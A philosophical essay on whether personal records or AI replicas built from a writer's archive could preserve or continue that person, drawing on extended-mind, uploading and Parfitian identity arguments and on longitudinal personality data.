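*The Extended Mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, contains the best-known argument for counting a record as part of a mind. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook that he takes everywhere. He and Inga each hear about an exhibition and go to see it. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, while Otto looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so if Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, Otto believed it before he looked.

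They don't count every written fact as a belief. Otto's notebook qualifies because it meets these conditions:

- He always has it with him and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- He can get the information easily.
- He trusts what he finds automatically.
- He accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason. (Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this one is necessary.)

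A dead person's archive fails the first three because the person can no longer consult or trust it. When Otto dies, his notebook stops being anyone's memory, even though every address is still in it. The writer's archive would mostly fail them even while the writer was alive. People rarely consult twenty years of old messages before acting, and a writer of 45 who finds an opinion from 25 may well think it is silly. The archive does best on the fourth condition, since the writer presumably meant most of the essays, but the writer didn't necessarily agree with the messages from other people.

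A replica that searches the archive before every reply and uses whatever it finds might come closer to meeting the conditions. But this would make the archive the *replica's* memory. It would be the writer's memory only if the replica were the writer, so the Otto example can't prove that the replica is the writer.

According to *Technology, Personal Information, and Identity*, Richard Heersmink applies the same idea to life stories, arguing that outside records can be part of a person's autobiographical memory, and therefore part of the self that this memory helps make up. A lifelog, such as a continuous recording from a wearable camera, would then deserve special protection. The paper rejects the idea that the self extends into records. It argues that a self is the perspective from which someone sees their life as one continuing whole, and that a record can shape or steady that perspective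 but can't have one. It still supports protecting diaries and albums that people depend on, partly because lifelogs have helped patients with memory disorders.

The objection may exclude too much, since a single neuron doesn't have a perspective either. Heersmink could reply that the perspective belongs to the person and the diary together. But the diary would then be part of a self only while someone was using it, so the reply doesn't work for a record whose author is dead.

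Floridi thinks that selves are informational structures, but his account of what holds the information together involves a body, the cognitive abilities of an animal, and consciousness, each developing from the one before. He thinks that a self, once it exists, could perhaps run on something other than its original body, though not on just anything. An archive might contain much of the right information without any of this organisation, which a replica would have to get from somewhere else.

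### How many bytes

The size of a record can be compared with the size of a memory, at least roughly. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely, and eight bits make a byte. Computers often store each letter as a byte, but English is so predictable that a reader can guess many letters before seeing them. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, found that each character carries only about 0.6 to 1.3 bits that a reader couldn't have guessed. At six characters a word, counting the space, a million words therefore come to

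$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 6 \times 1 \text{ bit} = 6{,}000{,}000 \text{ bits} = 750{,}000 \text{ bytes}$$

or 0.75 megabytes (MB). Shannon's range gives anything from 0.45 to just under 1 MB. A million words is a lot of writing, about ten long books, and it would fit on an old floppy disk.

The usual source for the capacity of human memory is a 1986 study by the psychologist Thomas Landauer. Earlier estimates started from the number of synapses, the connections between brain cells, which number between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* points out that nobody knows how many of these contribute to memory. Landauer instead measured what people could retain. His readers took in three words a second and kept about 0.4 bits of each, or 1.2 bits a second. At that rate, a person awake sixteen hours a day would retain about 1.8 billion bits over seventy years. His estimate from pictures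 was higher and his estimate from vocabulary was lower, and he settled on around a billion bits, or 125 MB.

At Shannon's rate of about 6 bits a word, a million words would then be 0.6% of what a person remembers. Landauer's readers kept a fifteenth of those bits. The percentage compares only sizes, because much of memory consists of faces, places and tunes the writer never described, and the record includes plenty the writer has forgotten. Landauer's estimate of memory also leaves out much of what makes a mind work, as is clear from the title of a follow-up by Landauer (1988), *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

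Turchin estimates that a person could deliberately record up to 10,000 pages, or about 10 MB of plain text. (At the two kilobytes a page he uses elsewhere, it would be 20 MB.) He assumes that someone could dictate up to 100 pages a day and would be unlikely to spend more than 100 days doing so. The estimate therefore depends on the person's patience, not on how much they have to remember. The largest diary Turchin mentions is by Robert Shields, who wrote an entry every five minutes for decades and left 35 million words.

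| What is measured | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| A million words | 6 million characters at 1 bit each | 0.75 MB |
| A hundred days of dictation | 10 million characters at 1 bit each | 1.25 MB |
| Shields's diary | 210 million characters at 1 bit each | 26 MB |
| What a person remembers | 1 billion bits | 125 MB |
| The brain's connections | 10¹⁵ connections at 8 bytes each | 8 billion MB |

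Shields's diary is about a fifth the size of Landauer's estimate, but a diary with an entry every five minutes must repeat itself a great deal, so it must hold far less than a fifth of what he knew. The last row comes from a 2008 study of what emulating a brain would require. If a record had to match that figure, no one could write enough. Someone who typed 100 words a minute through every waking hour of an eighty-year life would produce about 22 gigabytes of plain text, or 0.0003% of that figure.

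### If most of a mind is common to everyone

A record may not need to hold all the information in a person's brain. In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks how much information it would take to turn an average human brain into one particular person's. If people are mostly alike, someone could map one brain in detail and use a record to fill in how another person differs. This would make it easier to rebuild a mind from records, which Chalmers calls reconstructive uploading.

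Genes are Branwen's clearest case. A human genome takes up at least a gigabyte, but one person's differs from a reference copy at only about 5 million small points out of 3 billion, or 0.17%. Listing the differences takes about 125 MB, and perhaps much less with better encoding. Branwen also borrows an argument from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a life lasts about 10⁹ seconds, so there are 100,000 synapses to set for every second of experience. Hinton infers that the brain must learn mostly from raw perception. Since people perceive much the same world, Branwen thinks a lot of what they learn must be the same too.

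This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the 8 billion MB settles the matter. It is harder to say how much it leaves for the record to supply, because nobody has measured how much of what a person remembers is common to everyone. With Landauer's billion bits and 6 bits a word, the answer changes enormously with the guess:

| Share common to everyone | Left for the record | Words needed | Time at 1,000 words a day |
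|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.5 MB | 16.7 million | 46 years |
| 99% | 1.25 MB | 1.67 million | 4.6 years |
| 99.9% | 0.125 MB | 167,000 | 5.5 months |

Turchin's guess corresponds to the middle row. He assumes that conscious memory holds a gigabyte and thinks about 10 MB of it, or 1%, might contain most of what is unique and valuable. Conveniently, a person could dictate that amount in his hundred days, but he has no measurement to support the 1%.

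The table also assumes that every word adds something new about the person, which isn't true of any real archive. A small difference between two people may be impossible to find even in a large record. A six-digit safe combination takes only 20 bits to write down, yet the safe's owner could keep a diary for forty years without revealing it. So a record can distinguish two people only if it contains the difference between them or something that reveals it, however few bits that difference takes to describe.

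Branwen's use of heritability has a similar weakness. Twin studies attribute about half of the variation in measured human traits to genes, and he treats this as a major source of predictive power. But heritability describes differences across a population. It doesn't mean we can infer a particular person's traits from their DNA. By his own figures, common genetic variants account for only about 15% of the variation. Identical twins have nearly the same genome and still grow up with different opinions and memories.

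If a record leaves out a childhood event that the person can't easily recall, Branwen doubts that the event is crucial to who they are, and he thinks any lasting influence should show up in how they behave now. Abuse by parents might leave someone unable to form romantic relationships, for example, and he thinks the record needs only the inability. This works as long as the person's circumstances stay the same. Someone who avoids relationships out of shyness or grief would have a similar record, but the two could react very differently to a kind partner or a letter from their parents.

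Branwen is more convincing about measurement error in questionnaire answers. It would be strange to treat those random fluctuations as part of who someone is, so a record can omit them.

### Which facts to save

If only the differences matter and time is short, it makes sense to choose what to record. Turchin, who later built a replica of himself, advises recording facts that are predictive, unique and valuable. A fact is predictive if it helps to forecast what the person will do, and he suggests recording the most predictive facts first. But many of these are true of nearly everyone. Knowing that a person sleeps eight hours a night is very useful for predicting their sleep tomorrow, but it doesn't distinguish them from most other people.

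Uniqueness isn't enough either, because a detail also has to be predictive and important. The shape of a fingernail is unique but predicts almost nothing. An alarm set for 12:01 is unusual and predictive, but moving it to 12:02 would hardly matter to anyone. Turchin thinks his preference for Vermeer over Raphael is more important to who he is, even though it rarely affects what he does. He recommends making art because it tends to meet all the conditions, since an artist's style is individual, carries over to the next work and is often among the things that friends value most.

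By these standards, a page on why the writer gave up a view of marriage at 35 is worth much more than yet another message about being late for dinner, which adds very little. The page might help predict the writer's opinions on questions nobody has asked yet. People don't write such pages unless someone prompts them, so Turchin wants them to describe and test themselves as well as letting their devices collect data.

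His scheme depends on knowing in advance which facts are predictive, but he offers only suggestions for identifying them. One is that habits repeat in daily and weekly cycles, so a few cycles may reveal the rest. Another is that facts that often come to mind have probably already influenced the person. He also draws a curve of how quickly predictive power falls down the list, but it is his own estimate, and he says finding the true rate would take extensive psychological research.

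Value also depends on who is judging. If someone brought a dead poet back, Turchin says, the public would expect more poems, while the poet might prefer to find out what happened to his relatives and have a drink in a bar. A record chosen by friends could preserve the poems but miss these other interests. Even a good choice will go out of date as the person changes, so Turchin recommends repeating the main recording about every ten years, with shorter sessions each year.

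## Whether a copy rebuilt from records could be the same person

The most ambitious use for a record is to recreate the person who left it. Chalmers calls this reconstructive uploading. Besides the person's own writings, future builders could use brain scans and other medical data, genetic material, audio and video, and whatever other people say about the person.

He grants that all this may look inadequate, but he thinks a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, could use it to reconstruct much of the person. Human minds vary only within limits, so an AI that understood brains in general could rule out many of the structures that might otherwise have produced a given letter. With extensive video and detailed brain images, he thinks it might even build something close to a functional isomorph of the person's brain. A functional isomorph is a system whose parts affect one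 another exactly as the original's parts did, whatever it is made of.

An art project suggests how much a fairly narrow record can reveal. Karpus and Strasser describe how Laokoon, a group of Berlin artists, pieced together an anonymous woman's life from five years of her Google searches and filmed a re-enactment of it. When they found the woman, she said the result was often strikingly accurate, even about how she had felt. She eventually broke off her meeting with the actress who played her because she could no longer tell the re-enactment from her own memories, which also makes her a less reliable judge of its accuracy.

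If the AI builds a functional isomorph of Einstein, Chalmers says, then on the optimistic view this is like Einstein waking from a long coma, and on the pessimistic view it is at best like a copy of Einstein surviving. Chalmers also uses the coma comparison for a frozen brain that someone thaws and restarts. It fits that case better, because the brain exists the whole time, as a coma patient's does. Between Einstein's death and his reconstruction there would be only the records, so the comparison will mainly persuade people who already think that such a gap doesn't matter.

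### Dave and DigiDave

Chalmers thinks our attitude to reconstruction should probably follow our attitude to ordinary uploading, in which a machine scans a brain and a computer runs the result. He gives one argument that a person would not survive uploading and one that they would, both using the example of a man called Dave.

In the pessimist's argument, the scan leaves Dave unharmed. Afterwards there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most of us would say that BioDave is Dave and so keeps Dave's friends and possessions.

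1. If the scan leaves the brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain either.
3. So when the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

Step 2 is plausible because the computer ends up with the same contents whether or not BioDave, the biological original, survives. It would be strange if killing him made DigiDave, the digital copy, the same person as Dave.

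In the optimist's argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with a silicon circuit that does exactly the same job. After 100 months, none of the biological brain remains.

1. Each month, the person who leaves the operating theatre is the person who went in.
2. If that is true every month, the person at the end is Dave, because identity is transitive.
3. So Dave survives the gradual replacement.
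4. If he survives it over 100 months, he would survive it over hours, minutes or seconds, and finally all at once.
5. So Dave survives instant uploading.

If someone rejects step 1, Chalmers makes the replacements smaller, down to a single neuron. It is hard to believe that replacing one neuron kills anybody, since neurons die in all of us every day. If Dave instead dies by degrees, the normal replacement of matter in our brains might be killing us too. Chalmers also imagines Dave staying conscious throughout, and thinks an unbroken stream of consciousness is an extremely strong reason to say the person continues.

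The two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one argument fails. Chalmers thinks the pessimist should attack step 4 of the gradual argument, because Dave might survive only by passing through the intermediate stages. Many people think this way about the ship of Theseus. It remains the same ship if we replace its planks one at a time, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. Although Chalmers is optimistic, he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain.

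### No halfway stage

A copy made from writings has no intermediate stages in which the person is part brain and part archive, so steps 1 to 3 of the gradual argument don't apply to it. To argue that such a copy is the same person, an optimist has to accept step 4, then extend it from instant uploading to rebuilding someone from a stored scan years later, and then to rebuilding them from letters. Chalmers reasonably regards the stored scan as much like ordinary uploading with a delay. He is less convincing when he says that much the same options plausibly apply to other sources of information. A scan records the brain's structure, but someone working from letters has to guess it, and many structures fit the same letters. The gradual argument depends on every new part doing exactly what the old one did, and a guessed structure may not.

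The pessimist's argument applies almost unchanged to a replica built from records. A developer can build the replica while the writer is still alive, and hardly anyone would then say that the replica is the writer. The writer's death thirty years later doesn't change the replica. Step 1 is even easier to accept here than it was for Dave, because the replica is less like the writer than DigiDave is like Dave.

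An objection that seemed weak against gradual uploading is much stronger against a copy rebuilt from records. *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Goldwater, 2021) reports an argument by the philosophers Corabi and Schneider that however slowly uploading goes, there must be a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and a new being begins. Chalmers replied that gradual uploading has no such moment, because Dave's brain goes from 100% biological to 99% and so on. That is a good answer for Dave, but the writer's replica does begin at a particular moment, when someone first runs it.

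Goldwater doesn't think gradual replacement is uploading, because uploading makes a copy. A fax machine reproduces the marks from one sheet on another and leaves the first sheet where it was. Slowly replacing the parts of the first sheet would not produce a second one. So even if Dave could survive having his parts replaced, that gives him no reason to expect to survive being copied.

Goldwater concludes that uploading could preserve a person only if the person were information, as a novel is. A novel survives as long as any copy does, but a painting is lost when its canvas burns, however good the reproductions are. He thinks the leading theories of identity treat people more like paintings. If people were like novels, a developer could run fifty accurate replicas of a living writer. All fifty would have the writer's mind, and the living writer would have no special claim to be the original.

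Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, gives a reason why the speed of replacement might matter. An ordinary object's earlier state largely causes its later one. A chair, for example, is here and red now largely because it was here and red a moment ago. Philosophers call this immanent causation. Weber imagines an object with 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become established. After ten units, 97 parts are established if we replace one per unit, 85 if we replace five, and 70 if we replace ten. If we replace all 100 at once, no established part is left to cause the next state, and Weber thinks the old object is gone.

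If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled and someone reassembled the original matter in the original shape, he would call the result a replica too. The writer's copy has a weaker claim to be the original than the rebuilt statue does, because it doesn't even reuse the matter. The writer caused the essays, and the essays helped cause the copy, but this is one thing affecting another, as when a sculptor makes a statue. Weber's argument won't persuade everyone, as he admits, because it assumes that a person needs a continuing brain or something that gradually replaces it. Someone who thinks any cause is enough, as Parfit's widest version allows, can agree about statues but deny that people are like them.

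The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, arguing the pessimist's case, thinks destructive uploading is suicide if it differs from nondestructive uploading only in that the original dies. A critique published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies objects that Chalmers had already made this argument and that Pigliucci ignores gradual uploading. The point about gradual uploading is fair for brains, but it doesn't apply to a replica made from an archive, which has no gradual version.

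Pigliucci also warns against confusing a simulation with the real process. A computer model of a rainstorm isn't wet. Chalmers agrees about rain but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer, and he thinks consciousness is like computing because it depends on how a system is organised. Even if he is right, his argument covers only systems organised like the original brain, so it doesn't show that a language model trained on the writer's essays would be conscious.

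### When the original is still alive

Chalmers thinks the best reply to the pessimist comes from Parfit's discussion of fission. Suppose surgeons separate the halves of a person's brain and put each in its own body, and both halves keep working well. The two resulting people can't both be identical to the original, because they would then be identical to each other. Parfit says the original nevertheless has relation R to both of them, and that this is what matters in survival. An optimist can likewise say that Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, even if he isn't identical to either. Chalmers notes that this makes it awkward to explain why only BioDave should get Dave's house.

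Unlike the two halves of a brain in this story, the writer and the replica aren't equivalent. Parfit's chain requires strong psychological connections at every link, and a million words amount to only about 0.6% of what a person remembers, by Landauer's estimate. Any replica developers could build today would therefore presumably break the chain at the copying step.

Better guesses wouldn't necessarily repair it. If the AI invents a childhood holiday for the copy and happens to be right, the copy has an accurate picture of the holiday but doesn't quasi-remember it in Parfit's sense, because the holiday didn't cause the picture. The same problem affects Branwen's idea of starting from an average brain. The copy would know that fire burns, as the writer did, but it would have got this knowledge from other people. It would resemble the writer in this respect without being connected to the writer.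 (Inferences are harder to classify. If the AI works out the holiday from a bus ticket, the writer's trip did help to cause the copy's belief.)

Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory gives the optimist another reply to the pessimist. On this theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, as long as it is close enough. While BioDave lives, he is the closest, so DigiDave is only a copy. If the scan destroys BioDave, DigiDave is the closest, so he is Dave, which contradicts step 2 of the pessimist's argument. Chalmers says some people will find the theory unacceptable because it makes a person's survival depend on facts outside them. A replica of a living writer could be only a copy, then become the writer when the original died in another city. If two companies each ran an equally good replica after the writer's death, neither replica would be the closest,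 but if one company deleted its replica, the other could become the writer.

The requirement to be close enough rules out many of these cases. A diary may be the closest thing left of someone who died in 1850, but it isn't that person. An optimist who uses Nozick's theory must still show that a replica is close enough to the writer, not just that nothing else is closer.

### Slivers of a person

Karpus and Strasser think a replica could have some of what makes a writer who they are without being the same person. They call a small part of this a "sliver" of personhood.

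They distinguish a fully fledged replica, which would have the writer's whole psychology, from a "zombie" replica, which has no experiences but acts on the writer's beliefs and preferences. They consider the fully fledged kind about as remote as teleportation. Whether a zombie replica carries a sliver of the writer depends on whether psychological connections require consciousness, a question they don't try to settle. If consciousness isn't required, taking on a few of the writer's beliefs is enough.

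If consciousness is required, the zombie replica preserves nothing of the writer, but it could still pass small parts of the writer's psychology on to living people. On this proposal, a reader who talks to the replica and sincerely adopts the writer's view of rivers gains a psychological connection to the writer. The reader gains no such connection if the replica only provokes the opposite opinion, or if the reader reaches the same opinion independently.

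Karpus and Strasser acknowledge that books do this too. A replica differs because its developers deliberately give it as much information about the person as possible, and because it generates its own wording, perhaps simpler for a child. It therefore does some of the interpreting that a book leaves to the reader. If it misrepresents the writer, the reader may adopt an opinion the writer never had and attribute it to them.

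They also raise the obvious objection that, on their view, parts of Jesus and Muhammad would still exist in their followers. One could take this as a refutation, make consciousness or autonomy a condition of being a person, or accept the consequence and insist that slivers aren't people. The last response is consistent, but it makes a surviving sliver hard to tell apart from ordinary influence. Dennett's colleagues had agreed with him that his replica would not outlive him, and they deleted it after his death. If it carried a sliver of Dennett, they destroyed a little more of him, which seems an odd way to describe deleting a chatbot.

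Responsibility is another difficulty. If a replica strongly connected to a writer libels someone, we might be inclined to blame the writer, even if the writer never agreed to the replica. Karpus and Strasser find this repugnant and suggest that a causal connection may not be enough for responsibility.

They cite Campbell, Liu and Nyholm (2025), *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?*, for an alternative that keeps identity all-or-nothing. On such a view, a widow who talks to a replica is either talking to her husband or not. The replica may resemble him to some degree, with his jokes and most of his politics, but that doesn't make it partly him. This fits the earlier thought about pain, that either I will feel it tomorrow or I won't. It is also a clearer answer to the companies that Campbell and colleagues quote, one of which offers to let users "make a connection with" a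 dead loved one. If identity came in degrees, a company could truthfully say that it had preserved a small part of someone, and a grieving customer could easily hear a much larger promise.

Patrick Stokes distinguishes persons from selves. As Karpus and Strasser report his view, only a self can look forward to experiences, have them and remember them afterwards. He thinks that we could continue as persons, but not as selves, in a zombie replica, which behaves as we do but has no experiences. This explains two reactions that are otherwise hard to reconcile. A widow may recognise her husband in the replica, while the husband, when told in hospital of the plan to build it, may have been as afraid of dying as before. The drawback is that a person can then exist without any experiences, which is far from Locke's idea of a person as a being that is conscious of itself.

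### What the extra years are for

People want longer lives for different reasons, some of which don't require them to be there. In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2024) accept that a replica may not literally extend a person on the dominant theories of identity, but argue that it could still serve some of the aims of living longer, those concerning legacy, impact and relationships. According to Karpus and Strasser, Iglesias and colleagues also argue that most replicas won't extend anyone's subjective experience. A replica might therefore help a novelist who wants a series finished, but not one who wants to see a granddaughter grow up.

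Two commentaries from the following year are more doubtful. Battisti (2025), in *The Authenticity Requirement*, argues that using a replica for legacy or relationships can defeat its own purpose. This seems right when the aim is for the person to do something themselves. If the novelist wants to *write* the last volume, a replica's volume doesn't fulfil that wish, but if the novelist only wants readers to have an ending, it might, as might one by another author working from the notes. Lazaridis (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers*, finds it plausible that replicas could serve some aims, citing the case of a writer, but holds that they will matter when they are conscious.

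### Counterfeits and twins

In 2023 Dennett published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "The problem with counterfeit people". Karpus and Strasser take him to regard replicas as mere counterfeits, and offer their slivers as an alternative. Goldwater's comparison helps show what calling a replica a counterfeit assumes. People can forge paintings and banknotes, but an accurate copy of a novel isn't a forgery of the novel. So a replica can be a counterfeit of the writer only if the writer is more like a painting than a novel.

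A museum shop's labelled reproduction isn't a forgery either, so honest labelling would answer at least part of the complaint. Karpus and Strasser want replicas to disclose that they are digital and how strongly they are connected to the original, though they admit that the strength of the connection will be hard to determine.

Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, object to the word "twin". Engineers use it for a computer model that is constantly updated with data from a physical system. By that standard, a car's dashboard display is a digital twin, while a perfect but static 3D model of the car isn't. A grieving customer might mistake a replica for the person it models, though no engineer would mistake a model of a turbine for the turbine. Annoni and colleagues also point out that twins are two people, so anyone claiming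 that a replica *is* the original needs another word, such as "continuation".

They consider three things that "twin" could mean when the original is a person:

- **Behaviour:** People who know the writer can't reliably tell the replica's answers from the writer's.
- **Representation:** The replica also has the information behind the writer's character, and acts as one consistent agent at work, at home and with friends.
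- **Experience:** The replica also has experiences like the writer's.

They conclude that current systems fail on all three. For behaviour, they rely heavily on a test of the Dennett replica, in which they say experts and readers of a philosophy blog could reliably pick out the real Dennett. Karpus and Strasser, describing the same research, say that even experts found it difficult and that people outside philosophy did no better than chance. The two accounts of how the experts did are compatible, because experts could do much better than guessing and still make plenty of mistakes. But a test of one replica built on GPT-3, a model from 2020, can't show what newer systems can do.

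Annoni and colleagues have a better case on representation, because it doesn't depend on one test. They imagine a replica of Parfit, who loved photography. The replica might correctly guess that he did because many men of his background did. To represent Parfit, it would have to get the answer from something in his life, such as his trips to photograph Venice. This is the distinction between resembling the writer and being connected to him. On experience, they say that language models are almost certainly not conscious, and they like the suggestion that a replica resembles an actor playing a part.

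### Which year of the writer

Annoni and colleagues also ask which version of the writer a replica should match, and describe a trained model as a frozen snapshot. Whether a replica stays frozen depends partly on its design, since one that searches an archive can take in a living writer's new messages every day. But a replica built from twenty years of material may not be a snapshot at all, because it can combine opinions that the writer never held at the same time.

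Suppose the writer changed their mind once on each of ten questions between 25 and 45, at ten different times. The writer then went through 11 combinations of opinions, including the first and the last. A replica that takes each answer from any point in the archive could give any of

$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

combinations, and 1,013 of those never belonged to the writer at any age. Each answer could be a faithful quotation. The 45-year-old also remembers what the 25-year-old thought, but as something they used to believe. An undated archive doesn't mark the difference between a belief and a memory of one.

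This mixed copy doesn't continue any stage of the writer on the organism view, or on the narrow psychological view that requires the same brain. If we count only Parfit's direct connections, it may have some links to every stage, but no strong ones. The coma comparison works only if the copy continues the last stage, because coma patients wake up as they were when they fell ill. If the writer dies at 70 and the record stops at 45, even a perfect copy would be like a patient who had lost 25 years of memories. People survive amnesia, so an optimist could still call this survival.

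A developer could avoid the mixture by using records from a single year, but would have much less material. The lead author of *Who are you?* sent roughly 14,000 messages a year, so a copy of him at one age would draw on about that many and leave out most of his archive.

But suppose a developer builds a completely faithful copy of the writer at 25, with all the memories, hopes and opinions of that year. The writer is now 45 and has lost many of them. Which of the two has the better claim to be the 25-year-old?

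Several theories favour the living writer. On the organism view, only the writer is the same animal as the 25-year-old. On the narrow psychological view, and on Weber's, only the writer has the 25-year-old's brain. On Schechtman's narrative view, the writer can explain how the 25-year-old became the 45-year-old, while the copy's story stops twenty years ago. The copy might describe the early years better, but a life story must also fit the facts, and the copy lived through those years only if it is already the same person as the writer. Someone who believes in a further fact, as Swinburne does, would presumably expect it to stay with the living writer, though likeness could not prove this.

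If any cause of psychological continuity counts, Parfit's psychological criterion leads to a contradiction. Both the writer and the copy are now continuous with the 25-year-old, and the criterion doesn't allow branching, so neither is the 25-year-old. But the writer at 45 is still the writer at 44, because the copy contains nothing from that year and so doesn't create a second branch. And the writer at 44 was the 25-year-old, because nobody had built the copy yet. This is Reid's contradiction again, caused by copying rather than by forgetting. A defender could say that the future copy also prevents the writer at 44 from being the 25-year-old, but then whether people are their younger selves would depend on what a developer does next year. Parfit could reply that this is one more reason not to care about identity, since the writer has lost nothing that matters.

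On the closest-continuer theory, the answer depends on how we compare the candidates. If we compare the writer at 25 directly with both candidates twenty years later, and consider only psychology, the copy is closer, so the copy rather than the living writer is the same person as the 25-year-old. If we go forward a day at a time, the living writer is the only candidate for twenty years and the copy arrives too late. The second method seems much more sensible. Anyone who thinks that people are information, like novels, has more reason to choose the copy, because it reproduces the 25-year-old exactly, while the living writer has changed a great deal.

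Direct connections alone also favour the copy, and they can do so even when the copy is far from complete. If we use the earlier invented rates of loss, and assume that a replica without consciousness can have connections at all, we can work out when the living writer falls behind:

| Share of the 25-year-old's connections in the copy | If the writer loses 3% a year | If the writer loses 5% a year |
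|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23rd year | 14th year |
| 20% | 53rd year | 32nd year |
| 5% | 99th year | 59th year |

If the writer loses 5% of the connections to their 25-year-old self each year, a copy with only a fifth of those connections could be more closely connected to the 25-year-old than the writer is at 57. The living writer would still have an unbroken chain of connections to that earlier self, but Parfit doesn't rank the chain above direct connections.

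Karpus and Strasser expect that a person's connection to a replica would probably be weaker than the connection between that person at two different times. This is almost certainly true when those times are a week apart, but over forty years it depends on how much people change, which neither they nor Parfit measured.

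## Personality over twenty years and more: studies that follow the same people

In the 1930s the American psychologist E. Lowell Kelly gave questionnaires to engaged couples, and about twenty years later he asked them to answer again. His 1955 article, *Consistency of the Adult Personality*, reports how stable each person's ranking in the group was. Some of the questionnaires measured traits, while the Allport-Vernon scales measured values, meaning how much someone cared about things like religion, beauty or money.

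| Scale | Correlation over one year | Correlation over twenty years | Twenty years, error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence (trait) | .86 | .61 | .70 |
| Sociability (trait) | .78 | .45 | .56 |
| Religious values | .75 | .60 | .79 |
| Aesthetic values | .71 | .52 | .72 |
| Theoretical values | .71 | .51 | .71 |
| Economic values | .72 | .50 | .68 |
| Political values | .75 | .49 | .64 |
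| Social values | .68 | .32 | .45 |

The last column assumes that the true correlation shrinks by the same factor, *s*, every year. If *R* is the reliability of the test, the two figures for religious values give

$$R \times s = 0.75 \qquad R \times s^{20} = 0.60$$

Dividing the second equation by the first gives *s*¹⁹ = 0.80, so *s* is about 0.988 and *R* about 0.76. The correlation without error is then 0.60 / 0.76, or 0.79.

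Traits were not clearly more stable than values. Sociability was less stable than five of the six values, and religious values were the most stable of all. Attitudes were less stable than either traits or values. This fits a ranking Mason Crook suggested in 1941, with abilities the most stable, then traits, then attitudes, although Crook had little evidence about attitudes. Kelly's couples were a selective group, and the twenty years of the study included the Second World War, so other people at other times might have changed more or less.

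### What a correlation means for one person

A correlation of 0.60 is hard to picture. Suppose the writer was more extraverted than the median person at 25. If scores follow a bell curve at both ages, the chance that the writer is still above the median at 45 is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

When *r* is 0 this comes to 50%, the same as a coin toss, and when *r* is 1 it comes to 100%. At 0.60 it is about 70%. But measurement error has lowered that correlation. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 on both occasions, the correlation for the trait itself is

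$$\frac{0.60}{\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.80}} = 0.75$$

and the chance rises to about 77%. Of every 100 people who started above the median, then, about 30 seem to have dropped below it, but only about 23 really have.

A correlation can also compare how much a person changes with how much two people differ. If each score is measured in standard deviations from the average at the time, the squared gap between one person's two scores averages 2(1 − *r*), and the squared gap between two people picked at random averages 2. Taking the square root of each average shows that a person's typical distance from their earlier self is √(1 − *r*) times the typical distance between strangers.

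| Correlation | Chance of staying above the median | Distance from earlier self, if strangers are 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| .31 | 60% | 0.83 |
| .45 | 65% | 0.74 |
| .60 | 70% | 0.63 |
| .75 | 77% | 0.50 |
| .90 | 86% | 0.32 |

When the correlation between earlier and later scores is 0.75, people are half as far from their earlier selves as from a stranger. This counts only change relative to other people, so a rise in everyone's scores would add to the distance.

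Even when the correlation between scores at two ages is high, individuals can change a lot. If the writer scored one standard deviation above average at 25 and the correlation is 0.75, the best guess for age 45 is 0.75 standard deviations above average. But 95% of people with that starting score would fall between 0.55 below average and 2.05 above it.

### From college to forty

*Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals From College to Midlife* (Atherton et al., 2020) is the closest match to the writer's twenty years. It uses data on 508 students who entered the University of California at Berkeley in 1992. The students rated themselves on 60 statements about the Big Five in their first week, when they were 18 on average, and again at 22. Of these students, 251 answered once more at about 40. The correlations below are corrected for measurement error, and the last column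 is in standard deviations.

| Trait | Correlation, 18 to 40 | Correlation, 22 to 40 | Change in the average, 18 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .64 | .81 | +0.16 |
| Extraversion | .62 | .66 | −0.03 |
| Agreeableness | .52 | .61 | +0.64 |
| Conscientiousness | .52 | .57 | +0.98 |
| Neuroticism | .46 | .46 | −0.69 |

The students' rank order on personality traits changed almost as much during four years of college (average correlation .68) as during the next eighteen years (.62). A written record that starts at age 25 therefore probably misses the years when the writer's personality changed fastest.

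The average person at 40 was more conscientious than about 84% of the students had been at 18. To include this common rise in the distance from an earlier self, we add its square to the reshuffling. If scores were equally spread out at both ages, the squared distance is 2(1 − *r*) + *d*², where *d* is the change in the average, in standard deviations. For conscientiousness this is 0.96 + 0.96 = 1.92, compared with 2 for two random students, so the typical graduate had moved about as far from their 18-year-old self on this trait as two random students were from each other. For openness the squared distance is only about 0.75, which makes the distance about six-tenths of that between two random students. If we start at 22 instead of 18, the distance for conscientiousness falls to about three-quarters of that between two random students.

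The same people also rated the importance of goals such as wealth, family, religion and having fun. Goals were a little less stable than traits, with an average correlation of .49 between ages 18 and 40, compared with .55 for the Big Five. Religious goals were the most stable at .63 and economic goals the least at .36. Every kind of goal became less important on average, perhaps because people had reached some of them and given up on others.

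Traits and goals tended to change together. People whose extraversion rose more also came to give more weight to pleasure (the two changes correlated at .70), and those who became more conscientious came to give more weight to family (.53). These correlations don't show which change came first. Someone might become more careful after having children, or want children after becoming more settled.

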